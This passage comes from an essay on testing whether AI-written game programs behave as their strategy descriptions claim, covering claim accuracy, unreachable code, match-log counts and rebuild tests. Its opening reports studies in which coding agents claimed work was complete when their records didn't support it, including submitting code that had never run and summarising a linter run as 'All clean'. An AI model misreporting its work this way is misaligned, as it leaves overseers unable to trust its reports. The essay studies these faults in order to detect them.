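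*AgentSWE* (2026) is closer to game programs, because its coding agents build other agents, which then have to act on their own. The researchers compared the builders' final reports with the record of what they had done and found nine that the record didn't support, all claiming that the work was complete. Six came from tasks in which the builder made a new agent, and in four of those the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run.

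A game program could easily go wrong in the same way. A model might test a version that retreats correctly, edit it again to improve the attack, and submit the result with the sentence "tested: units retreat below 40% health". That sentence was true of the earlier version, but the last edit may have broken the retreat, and the model has no evidence either way.

Sometimes an agent does the work it reports but overstates what the result shows. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a tool that looks for likely errors in code. The agent filtered the output down to a line saying that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean." The line shows only that the tool finished its run, so the code could still have contained errors. Similarly, a model might run a match without a crash and report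 that its retreat works.

### How much weight the low rate can bear

People who rely on descriptions can reply that clear mismatches are rare in ordinary software. Even if the true rate in the pull-request study is nearer 5% than 2%, at least 19 out of 20 descriptions have no clear mismatch, and much of the remainder may be abandoned work. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of pull requests were consistently similar in meaning to the changes. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents over at least 504 steps of work and confirmed only 13 cases in which an agent claimed too much. In one of those cases, the agent said in the same message that its tests were failing because a package was missing, which would have given a careful reader some warning.

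This is a good reply to anyone who thinks models' descriptions are mostly fiction, but a weaker defence of any particular strategy description. Similarity in meaning is a loose test, since a description of a retreat will resemble code that contains a function called `retreatIfHurt`, whether or not the program ever calls it. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which also used similarity scores, warns that these scores may not fully capture factual correctness. Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model as an alternative to their own score. It flagged 60% of the pull requests, and only about 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were right.

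Strategy descriptions also tend to cover more than pull request descriptions. Many pull requests fix one bug or add one feature, and a reviewer can compare the text with a list of changed lines. A strategy description has to account for the behaviour of a whole program in situations that may never have come up in testing. It is reasonable to expect more errors in strategy descriptions, although nobody has measured the difference.

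Descriptions that admit a fault may deserve more trust than those that list achievements. In *AgentSWE*, 21 reports admitted failure or partial completion, and the record contradicted none of them. Danassis mentions a program that used only one of its vehicles, a weakness the model had noticed and offered to fix. So a reader can probably believe a model that writes that its program has no retreat, but a claim that the program retreats below 40% health needs checking against the code.

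## What counts as a match between a description and a program

People who disagree about whether a written strategy matches a program are often applying different standards. If a program contains a retreat rule but its units never retreat, one reader will call a description that mentions retreating accurate because the rule is in the code, and another will call it false because no unit retreats. Willis and colleagues required only that each program run without errors, Gong and colleagues compared descriptions with changes to the code, and *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* compared how programs played.

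The choice of standard can reverse a ranking of models. In *Spec2Game*, Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write small games such as Snake and Tetris from detailed specifications. This evidence is indirect, because the models wrote the games rather than programs that play them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 out of 100 for games that ran properly but 58 for following the specification, while Qwen3.8 Max scored 73 for both. A Qwen model judged how well the games followed the specification, which may have helped Qwen3.8 Max. In a set of 630 games from all the models, 387 passed every check on whether they ran, but 87 of those scored below 60 for following the specification. The models were much better at including the right objects, with an average score of 81, than at getting the rules right, with an average of 46.

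### Five standards and a constructed example

From weakest to strongest, a claim about a tactic can meet these standards:

1. The program contains code for the tactic.
2. The program can reach that code.
3. The code runs in real matches.
4. When the code runs, the units do what the description says.
5. Removing the code changes how the program plays.

The following description and program are constructed for illustration. The description reads: "Fast units harass workers. Units retreat below 40% health. All units attack the same target." This is the program:

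```
def play_turn(game):
    build(next_of("scout", "archer"))
    for unit in game.my_fighters:
        give_order(unit, choose_order(unit, game))

def choose_order(unit, game):
    if not game.enemy_units:
        return attack(game.enemy_spawn)

    target = nearest(game.enemy_units, unit)
    return attack(target)

    # Retreat when hurt
    if unit.health < 0.4 * unit.full_health:
        return move_away_from(target)
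```

The program alternates between building scouts, which are fast, and archers. An `attack` order makes a unit approach its target and strike once it is close enough. The enemy's units include its workers. `return` sends the order back and ends the unit's turn, so no code below it runs.

### The retreat that never happens

The retreat claim meets the weakest standard, because the program contains a health test, the right threshold and an order to move away. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a paper on readable programs for scheduling work, suggests checking that a model's explanation mentions only concepts that appear in the program and gets the direction of each effect right. The retreat claim would pass this check too, because health and retreat both appear in the program and low health leads to retreat. But the program can't reach the retreat rule, because `return attack(target)` has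 already ended the unit's turn.

Code like this is called unreachable. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a kind of dead code and notes that removing dead code doesn't affect what a program does. Deleting the last three lines of the constructed program wouldn't change how any match is played.

Existing tools can detect a rule that comes straight after a `return`, but they are much worse at detecting a condition that can never be true. Chen and colleagues assembled 62 patterns of unreachable code, and most got past both compilers and code editors. In a game program, a simple mistake about units of measurement could create such a condition. If the game records health in whole points from 1 to 100 and the retreat rule tests for `unit.health < 0.4`, no living unit will retreat, even if the rule is in the right place.

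The order of instructions matters in real game code too. In the scripting language for MicroRTS, a unit keeps the first action the script assigns to it, so a retreat instruction placed after an attack instruction would affect only units that had no attack to carry out. But a different order doesn't always change the play. In the sample case from *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, the rebuilt script gives training workers a lower priority than the original does, yet the two play identically because, when they train workers, they can't yet do anything else that would use the same resources.

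Suppose the model moves the retreat rule above `return attack(target)`. The program can now reach the rule, but whether it runs depends on the game. It won't run if the units win without getting badly hurt, or if, like the Vultures in the earlier example, they die before their health can trigger it.

When the rule does run, the hurt unit moves away from the nearest enemy, which may take it towards another enemy or into a corner. If units can't heal, the unit keeps retreating until no enemy units are left. The description "Units retreat below 40% health" is still true, although some readers would expect the unit to reach safety or rejoin the fight.

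Removing the working rule would change how the program plays, but not necessarily for the worse. Suppose an archer is fighting a swordsman. Each has 100 health and deals 20 damage a turn. The archer acts first, and the swordsman is fast enough to catch it and strike in the same turn. Without the retreat rule, the archer shoots five times and wins with 20 health left. With the rule, it shoots four times, falls to 20 health, runs away and dies. The claim still meets all five standards, because they concern the accuracy of the description and not the quality of the strategy.

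Good play doesn't confirm a description either. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) describes a model that made progress in a puzzle game while wrongly believing it had collected an item.

The strictest standard also requires a way to tell whether play has changed. The MicroRTS study used three measures: how often two programs choose the same action, how often they get the same result against the same opponents, and how much they differ in the units they build and the resources they collect. Rebuilt programs got the same result as the originals in 84% of pairings, compared with about 62% for programs picked at random.

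The researchers used all three measures because each has a weakness. Routine worker actions inflate the first, similar match results mean little if almost any program would beat the opponents, and unit counts leave out what the units do. A retreat rule affects only a few actions in a long match, so removing it could leave all three measures almost unchanged even if the rule saves some units. Counting retreats in the match logs would be a more direct check.

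### Tactics that appear without code of their own

The harassment claim fails even the weakest standard because the program has no harassment code. It never checks whether an enemy is a worker or whether one of its own units is a scout. Its play can still look like harassment on a replay, as can the play of any program that attacks the nearest enemy.

Miseri's game has commands only for moving and shooting, so any harassment has to be a pattern of the two, and the lack of a "harass" command doesn't show that the description is false. A fair checker should look for a rule that would reliably produce the pattern. One way is to imagine a scout three squares from a soldier and five from a worker. A program that harasses workers would at least sometimes send the scout past the soldier, but this one always attacks the soldier. The claim that it harasses workers is therefore false, although "scouts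 often kill workers" might be true.

The claim that all units attack the same target is false for a similar reason. The program's targeting code runs in every battle, but each unit chooses its own target. Suppose two units stand at positions 0 and 10 on a line, with enemies at 4 and 7. The first unit attacks the enemy at 4, and the second attacks the enemy at 7. If the units stood at 0 and 1 instead, both would attack the enemy at 4, so a tightly packed army might often appear to follow the description. But the claim is about all units, so one ordinary counterexample refutes it. For the claim to be true, the program would have to choose one target before the loop and give it to every unit.

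Some people would judge descriptions of these tactics more leniently. If a coach wants to know what the program did in last night's match, "it harassed the workers" may be a good answer, regardless of the code. Using that answer to predict a match against an opponent who keeps soldiers in front of their workers is riskier.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes a search for short programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. It treats the successful programs as "mechanistic hypotheses" and doesn't claim that the players decide that way. A description based only on replays of a game-playing program should also be treated as a hypothesis, but a checker can read the program's code to find out whether it is right.

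### Measuring accuracy and coverage

False claims and omissions need separate measures:

accuracy = true claims ÷ all the claims in the description

coverage = important behaviours that the description reports correctly ÷ all important behaviours

Take the version of the constructed program with the working retreat rule, and suppose the model adds two sentences to the description: "The program builds scouts and archers in alternation. When no enemy units are left, it attacks the enemy spawn." The description now makes five claims:

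| Claim | True of the program? |
|---|---|
| Fast units harass workers | No |
| Units retreat below 40% health | Yes |
| All units attack the same target | No |
| The program builds scouts and archers in alternation | Yes |
| It attacks the spawn when no enemy units are left | Yes |

Three of the five claims are true, so accuracy is 60%. The program has four behaviours that matter in play: alternating between the two types of unit, retreating when hurt, attacking the spawn at the end, and sending each unit after the enemy nearest to it. The description includes the first three but not the last, so coverage is 75%.

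A description can easily score well on one measure and badly on the other. If the whole description were "The program builds scouts and archers in alternation", its accuracy would be 100% and its coverage 25%. A description that reported all four behaviours but added eight tactics the program lacks would have 100% coverage and 33% accuracy.

Models may tend to write longer, more detailed descriptions than people do. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) compares people's and models' explanations of how to solve chess puzzles. The people usually gave only the key ideas, while the models tended to describe every move in detail. In one example, the model's explanation mentions capturing a pawn when the piece on that square is a knight. The error is small, but according to the paper, such errors could lead a player to choose the wrong move.

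Both percentages depend on how the checker counts. A model whose description has three correct claims out of five could raise its accuracy from 60% to 80% by adding five trivial truths, such as "the program gives orders to its units". A checker could count "units retreat below 40% health" as one claim, or as two, one about retreating and one about the threshold. Coverage depends on which behaviours the checker decides matter. The removal test helps to rule some out, because a description can omit a behaviour that makes no difference to any game. Two careful people could still list different behaviours, so a coverage score means little without the list used to calculate it.

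Some researchers would not use percentages. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, call a text unfaithful if any part of it lacks support in its source. By that definition, the constructed description is unfaithful, and so is a description with four true claims out of five. The rule makes sense when one error could do serious harm, but it treats a description with a single wrong number the same as one that is entirely invented.

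Li and colleagues also distinguish statements that contradict the source from those that the source neither supports nor contradicts. This distinction works differently for programs, because a program is the complete set of instructions. A vaccine trial may still have taken place if a news article doesn't mention it, but the claim that units retreat is false if the program has no rule that could make them retreat. The code isn't enough to check a claim about reasons, such as "scouts attack workers because this opponent's economy is weak", which needs evidence from matches. Yang and colleagues looked for such evidence when they checked models' explanations of losses.

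Cai and colleagues combine both kinds of fault in one score. For each part of the specification, such as rules or player controls, they use this formula:

score = 100 × (share of requirements met − deviation level ÷ 3), with a minimum of 0

The deviation level, from 0 to 3, measures how far the game adds mechanisms that the specification doesn't contain or allow. A game that meets 90% of the requirements but has a deviation level of 1 scores 57. A single score makes it easy to rank models, but people deciding how to use a description also need to know whether the game leaves out something required or adds something extra, and they can't tell that from a low score.

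Another test is whether a reader can predict the program's moves from the description alone, which requires the description to be accurate and to cover the program's behavior. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had models write programs for card betting games, then generated a step-by-step description from each program. Independent readers who saw only the descriptions correctly predicted the program's move in all 755 situations sampled from 100 programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

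This result shows that a description can match a program almost perfectly. However, these descriptions were procedures derived from finished code rather than a model's own account of its strategy, and the programs played card games with a limited set of actions. A similar description of a real-time strategy program might be nearly as long as the code.

### Vague words

"Plays aggressively" is hard to check against code because it could mean that a program attacks early, builds more soldiers than workers, or never retreats. LLM Skirmish describes Gemini 3 Pro's early strategies as "simple and aggressive", which has the same problem, but it also says that the model's favourite strategy is to build cheap fighters and rush the enemy base, which a reader could look for in the code. In the MicroRTS experiment, GPT-4 described an instruction to attack the closest enemy as "an aggressive stance",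 which adds only an opinion to an instruction that can be checked.

A fair checker should mark a vague claim as uncheckable unless the program contradicts every reasonable reading of it. For example, a claim that the program plays aggressively is false on any ordinary definition if its army never leaves its base. The checker should also leave uncheckable claims out of the accuracy figure and report how many there were. Adding two uncheckable claims to the five-claim description would raise its accuracy from 60% to 71% if they were counted as true, or lower it to 43% if they were counted as false.

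A description can include words like "aggressive", because players use them and usually understand one another, but it should get no credit for them. A model that means "attacks from the first turn" can easily write that instead.

### Tactics that are present but badly done

A program can contain a tactic that works only some of the time. In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability* (2025), a model wrote strategies for Connect Four, and the researchers ran a verifier to search for ways the opponent could still win. In one case, the model's player missed an obvious win. In another, the opponent had three discs in a diagonal with an empty slot at each end, a double threat that the program had no rule to prevent. The model couldn't identify this problem on its own, but it readily wrote a rule to prevent it after the researchers explained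 it.

A fair checker could have accepted "tries to block double threats" as a description of the earlier program, provided that the program blocked some of them. "Blocks double threats" would have been false, because most readers would take it to include diagonal ones, which the program did not block. In the constructed example, "units retreat" is true of a unit that runs into a corner, but "units retreat to safety" is not.

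People can reasonably disagree about how much credit a partial match deserves. If a description gave a threshold of 40% and the code used 35%, the claim would be wrong as written. Few players would care, but a programmer looking for bugs would want the exact figure. Cai and colleagues score some of their requirements 0, 1 or 2, which allows for partial credit.

### Conditions that never arise

A rule can also be coded correctly but never run during a test. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, classified 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by running each one for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They labelled a program cooperative if it cooperated in every round. The test gives the same label to a program that always cooperates and to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.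 That was enough for their purpose, which was to see whether models could predict this one behaviour from the code. But the test couldn't confirm that tit for tat retaliates, because the opponent never defects.

In a very small game, a checker can test a program on every possible history. Willis and colleagues did this for games with four players and seven rounds. In each round, zero to three of a program's opponents may cooperate, which gives four possibilities, so the program may have to choose a move after any of 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ + 4⁶ = 5,461 histories. The 20-round games in the rest of their study have more than 366 billion. A rule that applies only from the tenth round on would never run in the seven-round game. Real-time strategy games have far too many situations to test them all.

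If a description says "units retreat below 40% health" and the code contains a working rule for this, but no unit fell below 40% in the matches, a fair checker should conclude that the claim is true of the code but unconfirmed in play, not that the tactic is missing. A rule that no opponent could ever trigger is different, because readers of the description will expect units to retreat sometimes.

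How much an untriggered rule matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A rule for retreating badly hurt units may not matter to someone preparing for a single known opponent that never triggers it, but it matters to someone entering the program in a tournament, where another opponent might trigger it.

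## Testing the description by running the program

A rule can be in the code and never affect a match, so finding out what a program does requires running it and recording what happens. The claim "Units retreat below 40% health" is easy to test because it names a condition and an action that a match log can record.

### Counting retreats

The tester has to decide what counts as an opportunity to retreat and what counts as a retreat. One workable definition is:

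```
for each living unit, on each turn:
    if its health has just dropped below 40%
       and an enemy is within 5 squares
       and a free square lies farther from that enemy:
        add 1 to opportunities
        if the program orders the unit to move farther away:
            add 1 to retreats
```

The conditions exclude cases that wouldn't count against the description, such as a unit with nowhere to go. The log records the order given to the unit rather than where it ends up, because a unit fleeing a faster enemy may end the turn closer to it.

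Suppose the program has 200 opportunities to retreat and never does. If its true retreat rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^200. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of opportunities gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. The result rules out a program that retreats every time, as the description claims, but not one that retreats very rarely. A program with a true rate of 1% would have a 13% chance of showing no retreats.

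The calculation assumes that the opportunities are independent, but often they aren't. In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, the Connect Four player and two of its three opponents always made the same move in the same position, so a repeat match against either of those opponents was identical to the first. Even when matches vary, ten units hurt in one battle provide less evidence than ten hurt in ten separate battles. A cautious tester would vary the maps and opponents and count only one opportunity per match.

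The count also needs a comparison, because units can move away from an enemy for other reasons. These invented figures show how two control programs help:

| Program | Orders to move away |
|---|---|
| Known to have no retreat rule | 14 of 200 |
| Being tested | 17 of 200 |
| Known to have a working retreat rule | 192 of 200 |

The program without a retreat rule attacks the weakest enemy it can see, so its units sometimes move away from the nearest one. The tested program made 17 such moves, and chance could explain the excess over the program without the rule, so they are not evidence of a retreat rule. The program with a working retreat rule tests whether the log counts these moves correctly. If it also made only about 14, the tester should suspect a fault in the counting.

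Kiting, in which an archer shoots while backing away, can also distort the count because archers do it at any health. The tester can account for this by counting the same orders from healthy units. If 60% of both healthy and hurt archers back away, the behavior doesn't depend on health.

Some tests check only whether a behaviour ever occurs. *RTSGameBench* (2026) tests whether real-time strategy games follow their designs. For each rule, it checks separately whether the rule takes effect at the right time and whether it has the right effect. A check passes if the expected behaviour occurs in at least one of six playthroughs. This is a reasonable way to establish that a rule exists, but it can't support a claim that units retreat whenever they are hurt, because a program whose units retreated in only one match in ten would have a 47% chance of passing.

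Win rates are even less useful for this purpose. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems by their behaviour, describes two imaginary coding agents that pass the same tests, one by fixing the bug and the other by hard-coding answers for the failed cases. Similarly, two game programs can win equally often even if only one of them retreats.

### Staging the condition and removing the rule

If hurt units are rare in ordinary matches, the tester can start the game with one on the board. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) tests games that coding agents build from written designs. When normal play doesn't reach a rule, the benchmark sets up a state that meets the rule's conditions and has a program play from there.

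A staged position has to be fair. *GameASG-Bench* (2026), another test of model-built games, requires each position to be legal, reachable in ordinary play, and set up so that it doesn't already produce the result being tested. For the retreat claim, the tester could place a unit at 39% health three squares from an enemy with open ground behind it, but couldn't start the unit already retreating. *Fig* (2026), which stages situations in games to bring out particular behaviours, uses a set-up only after automated checks confirm that the game's original rules still hold and that the change has its intended effect.

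A tester can stage the same position several times, changing only the unit's health, say to 60%, 41%, 39% and 10%. If the description is right, the unit attacks in the first two and retreats in the others. A program that attacks in all four has no working retreat rule for that position, while one that retreats only at 10% probably has a lower threshold than the description states. If the program uses no randomness, one run at each health level is enough.

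Programs that store information during a game, such as which enemy each unit is chasing, are harder to test this way because that record is missing when a game starts halfway through. The tester can avoid this problem by playing from a normal opening against an opponent written to wound units without killing them.

Deleting a rule from the code can then show whether that rule causes the behavior. The tester copies the program, deletes only the retreat rule from the copy, and runs both versions from the same positions with the same random seeds (the numbers that fix all the game's chance events). In the constructed example, where the program can never reach the rule, both versions would give identical orders. If the rule works, the orders first differ when a unit falls below 40% health. Later differences are harder to interpret because the two matches are no longer the same.

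Code can be useful even if the program gives identical orders without it. A program could have two retreat rules, one for individual units and one for the whole squad, and either might still trigger the retreat if the other were removed. The tester would have to remove both to see a change. This is easier in programs like the Connect Four player, where each tactic is a separate module and developers can often add or remove one without rewriting the rest.

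The tester can check whether the rule affects results by running the two versions in pairs of matches with the same seed. *From Domain Knowledge to Composable Reactive Code* (2026) pairs games this way to compare model-written strategies for the card game Taki, and applies McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different results. For example, if the results differ in 18 of 200 pairs and the version with the retreat rule wins 14 of those, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time if the rule made no difference.

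### Behavioural fingerprints

In a small enough game, a tester can try every situation. Willis and colleagues did this with the programs their models wrote from "collective" and "selfish" strategies. They ran each program 30 times for each of the 5,461 histories in the four-player, seven-round game and recorded how often it cooperated next. They call the resulting list a behavioural fingerprint. A program that always cooperates has a fingerprint of all 1s, and one that flips a coin has numbers close to 0.5.

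To see whether the two instructions led to different play, they averaged the fingerprints in each group and calculated:

separation = distance between the two groups' averages ÷ typical distance of a program from its own group's average

| Game | Model | Collective programs cooperate | Selfish programs cooperate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% | 2.0 |
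| Public goods | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% | 0.9 |
| Public goods | GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Collective risk | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 19% | 1.7 |
| Collective risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 70% | 22% | 1.3 |
| Collective risk | GPT-5.4 Mini | 91% | 24% | 2.0 |
| Common pool | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 28% | 0.7 |
| Common pool | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33% | 12% | 0.6 |
| Common pool | GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 15% | 1.4 |

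Every model wrote more cooperative programs when the prompt asked for collective strategies, so the instructions affected the code, but the size of the effect varied a lot. A separation of 0.6 means that the two averages are closer together than a typical program is to the average of its own group. The models also differed in how much their programs cooperated under the same label. In the common pool game, Gemini's collective programs cooperated after 33% of histories, not much more than Claude's selfish ones at 28%.

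These results concern a broad disposition, and a program can have the right disposition without following its plan. For example, a program that contributes only if all three opponents contributed last round will probably still look collective, even if its plan was to contribute if at least two did. Averages can also hide large differences, because 4,096 of the 5,461 possible histories (75%) lead up to the seventh and final round. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs cooperated much more than the other models' did in every round except the last, but the difference barely shows on the researchers' main plot.

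The same fingerprints could test individual claims in a description. For the plan above, a tester would check that the cooperation rate is 1 after every history in which two or three opponents contributed last round, and 0 after all the others. This covers every history except the empty one before the first round. If the program uses randomness, a rate of 0 would not be conclusive, because a program with a true rate of up to about 10% could still show no cooperation in 30 runs. Willis and colleagues didn't compare the fingerprints with the wording of the plans, and they warn that play in a short four-player game may not reflect play in the larger, longer games they study elsewhere in the paper.

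### Rebuilding the program from its description

Another way to test a whole description is to have someone write a new program from it and compare how that program and the original play. Researchers at the University of Alberta introduced this reconstruction test in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023), and Bashir's master's thesis there, *LINT* (2024), describes it in more detail. They used GPT-4, now a very old model, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

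One copy of the model explained each MicroRTS program in writing, and a second rebuilt the program from that explanation and a guide to the programming language. A third checked the explanation for programming terms, so that the first could not simply pass on the code. The researchers ran the original program against ten opponents and recorded what the rebuilt one would have done in each state, then repeated the comparison with the roles reversed.

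As described earlier, the best of five rebuilds matched the original's actions about 94% of the time. Bashir compared this with two alternatives that used no explanation. When GPT-4 wrote programs for the same map, the best of five matched only 34%, so the explanations clearly carried information. But choosing the existing program closest to the original in the units it trained and the amount of resources it gathered gave an 82% match.

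The rebuilt versions of ten human-written Java programs did better still, matching 98% of actions. That fell to 85% after Bashir added 71 lines of useless code to each original. GPT-4 was probably much better at Java than at the special language of the other programs. The Java programs also came from a public collection on GitHub, so some of them may have been in its training data.

A successful rebuild doesn't prove that every sentence of the description is true. Bashir prints one partly misleading explanation that still led to a rebuilt program with identical play. It describes a barracks near enemy territory, "effectively establishing a forward base", but the instruction only places the barracks on the enemy-facing side of the worker, wherever the worker is. The explanation also mentions harvesting "up to 25 units", which sounds like an amount of resources but is the number of workers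 to send. The second copy of the model correctly used 25 as the number of workers, so the rebuilt program played correctly, but a person who planned a match around the forward base would have been misled.

A failed rebuild is also hard to interpret, because the model that rebuilds the program can make its own mistakes. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tested whether models could encode an input and then recover it, and found that they often lost information or invented details. *claimcheck* (2026) reviews similar tests on formal mathematical statements and cites a 2025 comparison in which translating a statement back and forth scored 0.65 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while the alternative scored 0.85.

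The description may also be accurate but not detailed enough. *Credo* (2026), which rebuilds AI agents' programs from structured descriptions, notes that choices such as when to use a fallback can change behaviour even if the overall strategy stays the same. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses this effect to check whether a set of software tests can catch faults. It has a model describe only the general purpose of some code, has a model rewrite the code from that description, and runs the tests on the altered versions.

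A failed rebuild shows only that this model couldn't reproduce the program's play from this text. To find out whether the text is at fault, a tester could give the same model a precise description that a person has checked against the code. If that rebuild succeeds, the original description is the most likely cause of the failure.

Another option is to make several rebuilds, say five, and keep them all instead of only the best. If hurt units retreat in all five rebuilds but never in the original, the description probably says, falsely, that they retreat. If the rebuilds differ in which units they train, the description probably leaves that choice out.

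The rebuilt program should also reproduce the original's faults. Bashir notes that the version of the test for ordinary programming problems would score a readable sorting program 0 if a bug made the program fail every test case. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (2026), which rebuilds ordinary software from descriptions, avoids penalising a rebuild for failing tests that the original also fails.

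Shadarevian and colleagues asked readers to predict the program's moves from a description, so no one had to write code. This tests the description more directly, but only in the situations the tester chooses.

### Recovering a program from its play

A tester can still learn a lot by watching a program play, even without its code or a description. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to reproduce 75 programs from their play in five different games. Models had written these programs for the CodeClash tournaments. In each of five rounds, a model saw records of 20 matches and could write up to five opponents to test how the hidden program responded before submitting its attempt.

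Rahmani and colleagues scored each attempt by how far its actions were from the hidden program's in the same states, with 0 for identical actions and 1 for completely different ones. In poker, for example, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small error and folding as a large one. They then calculated how much the model's best attempt reduced this distance compared with a simple starter program. If the starter's average distance was 0.50 and the best attempt's was 0.14, the model had reduced it by 72%.

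On the standard set-up, the best model, GPT-5, closed 72% of the gap on average, and the weakest, GPT-oss-120b, closed 34%. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.5's average distance fell from 0.15 to 0.08 when the researchers gave it a better coding tool and had it reason for longer, so the standard results are not an upper limit.

Probing improved the average for some models and made almost no difference for others. GPT-5 wrote a BattleSnake opponent that avoided both walls and occupied squares so that matches would last longer and reach more varied positions. GPT-5.4 Mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing, which would reveal little about how a program reacts to an attack. Testing whether units retreat also requires an opponent that damages them.

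The researchers also replaced the match records with a model's written summary of the behaviour. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the average distance rose from 0.23 to 0.35. For GPT-5, it was about the same (0.17 with summaries and 0.16 with records), and summaries worked better in Halite, a game of controlling territory. But the summaries generally lost details about which action the program took in which state, and a claim such as "below 40% health" depends on those details.

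A recovered program gives the tester an independent account to compare with the author's description. After watching one BattleSnake program, GPT-5 concluded that it seemed to rule out unsafe moves, head for the nearest food and break ties in favor of vertical moves. If the program's author had described it as hunting other snakes, a tester would have good reason to look more closely.

But an attempt can score highly and still lack a tactic. Suppose a retreat rule determines 2% of a program's actions. An attempt that reproduces everything except that rule has an average distance of at most 0.02. If the starter's distance was 0.50, the attempt has closed at least 96% of that distance. Rahmani and colleagues recognise that rare states can matter more than the score suggests. They also note that different programs can play almost identically, so a recovered program may not contain the same rules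 as the original. Even imperfect copies were useful, however. Models wrote opponents that beat the original more often when they saw a recovered program than when they saw only the rules of the game.

### Proving a claim for every case

Formal verification is meant to replace a sample of matches with a proof that covers every case. The Connect Four researchers used a model checker, a tool that follows every possible sequence of moves from a starting position. The whole game was too large to check, so they fixed the opening moves in six different ways. The checker proved that the program would win from each of those positions whatever its opponent did.

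Winning matches could not have established this on its own. The program won every game against its three AI opponents, including ten against the one that plays with some randomness, but the researchers say the program can lose in situations they haven't handled.

The proofs are only about winning, though, and a program could win from all six positions without following the strategy in its description. To check the description, the tester would have to state a tactic as a property, for example "if three yellow discs are in line and the fourth slot is available, yellow plays there".

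A property like that can be easier to check than a guaranteed win because it concerns one decision at a time. For example, a simple retreat rule might depend only on a unit's health, in whole points from 1 to 100, and the position of the nearest enemy. With 39 health values below the threshold and 24 enemy positions within two squares in any direction, there are 936 cases, and a computer could check them all almost instantly. The number grows quickly once walls, other units and the program's memory also affect the decision, and the tester then has to go back to sampling or prove the property from the code.

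The checker also helped when a proof failed, because it produced the exact moves that led to a loss. The researchers wrote tests that forced the same moves, to confirm that a later version no longer lost that way. A tester could do the same with a position in which a unit should have retreated, rerunning it after each edit to catch a retreat that worked in one version and broke in the next.

### Tests that miss the positions that matter

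Most game programs are too complex to check exhaustively, so the result depends on which matches the tester runs. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* provides the clearest evidence of how this can go wrong. Its code contains a game's rules rather than a strategy, but the sampling problem is the same.

One experiment used a chess-like game on a 5-by-5 board. If neither side had won after 100 moves, the player with more pieces won. This rule decided about 2.5% of games between players who moved at random, but about half of games between competent players, whose games were much more likely to last that long.

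The researcher gave a model the rules without this one, had it write the code, and tested the code on about 40 random games. The chance that such a test misses a rule altogether is:

chance of missing it = (1 − r)^N

Here r is the share of random games that the rule decides, and N is the number of games in the test. The chance that a test includes no games decided by this rule is 36% with 40 games, about 5% with 120 and 0.6% with 200. Nine of 20 versions of the code passed with perfect accuracy, and none of their test samples included a game that the rule decided. When a search program used these nine versions to choose its moves, it scored 34.5% against an opponent that had the full rules, counting draws as half a win. With the full rules on both sides, it would have scored 49.9%.

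Adding more random games isn't always the best remedy. The paper also presents Beacon, a small game built to show the problem, in which players must work out hidden information. A faulty program made no errors in 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but lost every game it played against a competent opponent. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent player exposed four errors.

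The choice of opponents can therefore matter more than the number of matches when testing a retreat claim. If only 2% of matches against a weak opponent leave a unit badly hurt, the tester needs about 150 matches for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. A few matches against an opponent that attacks hard could provide far more opportunities to check whether hurt units retreat.

Finding a missing rule doesn't ensure that a model will add it. In 12 further runs of the chess-like game, GPT-5.4 models saw the correct results printed beside their own wrong ones but never added the missing rule. When the written rules included it, they coded it correctly at once. So if a test shows that hurt units don't retreat, telling the model in words what the program should do is probably better than giving it only a log of dead units.

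Omissions from a description are the hardest faults to test for. A tester can set up a situation to check each claim in the text, but has nothing to guide the search for behaviour the text doesn't mention. Varied matches against strong opponents may reveal it. Otherwise, someone has to find it by reading the code.

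## Whether another language model can do the checking

Testing a description by running the program takes a lot of preparation. Giving a second language model the description and the program and asking which claims are true would take much less work. Researchers already use judge models for similar jobs. Yang and colleagues, for example, had GPT-5 read the CodeClash transcripts. But a judge model that only reads the program has to work out what it will do without running it.

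### Predicting play from code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this ability on game-playing code with a benchmark called SPARC. It uses the 239 Prisoner's Dilemma programs that they had labelled by running each one against an opponent that always cooperates. The programs come from a public library and average 76 lines. A model reads one and predicts whether the program cooperated in all ten rounds, which amounts to checking the claim "always cooperates with a cooperator" from the code alone.

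The researchers also tried two altered versions of the code. In one, they removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often give the strategy away, with meaningless labels. In the other, they scrambled the names of functions and variables as well. These are the scores for some of the 12 models:

| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
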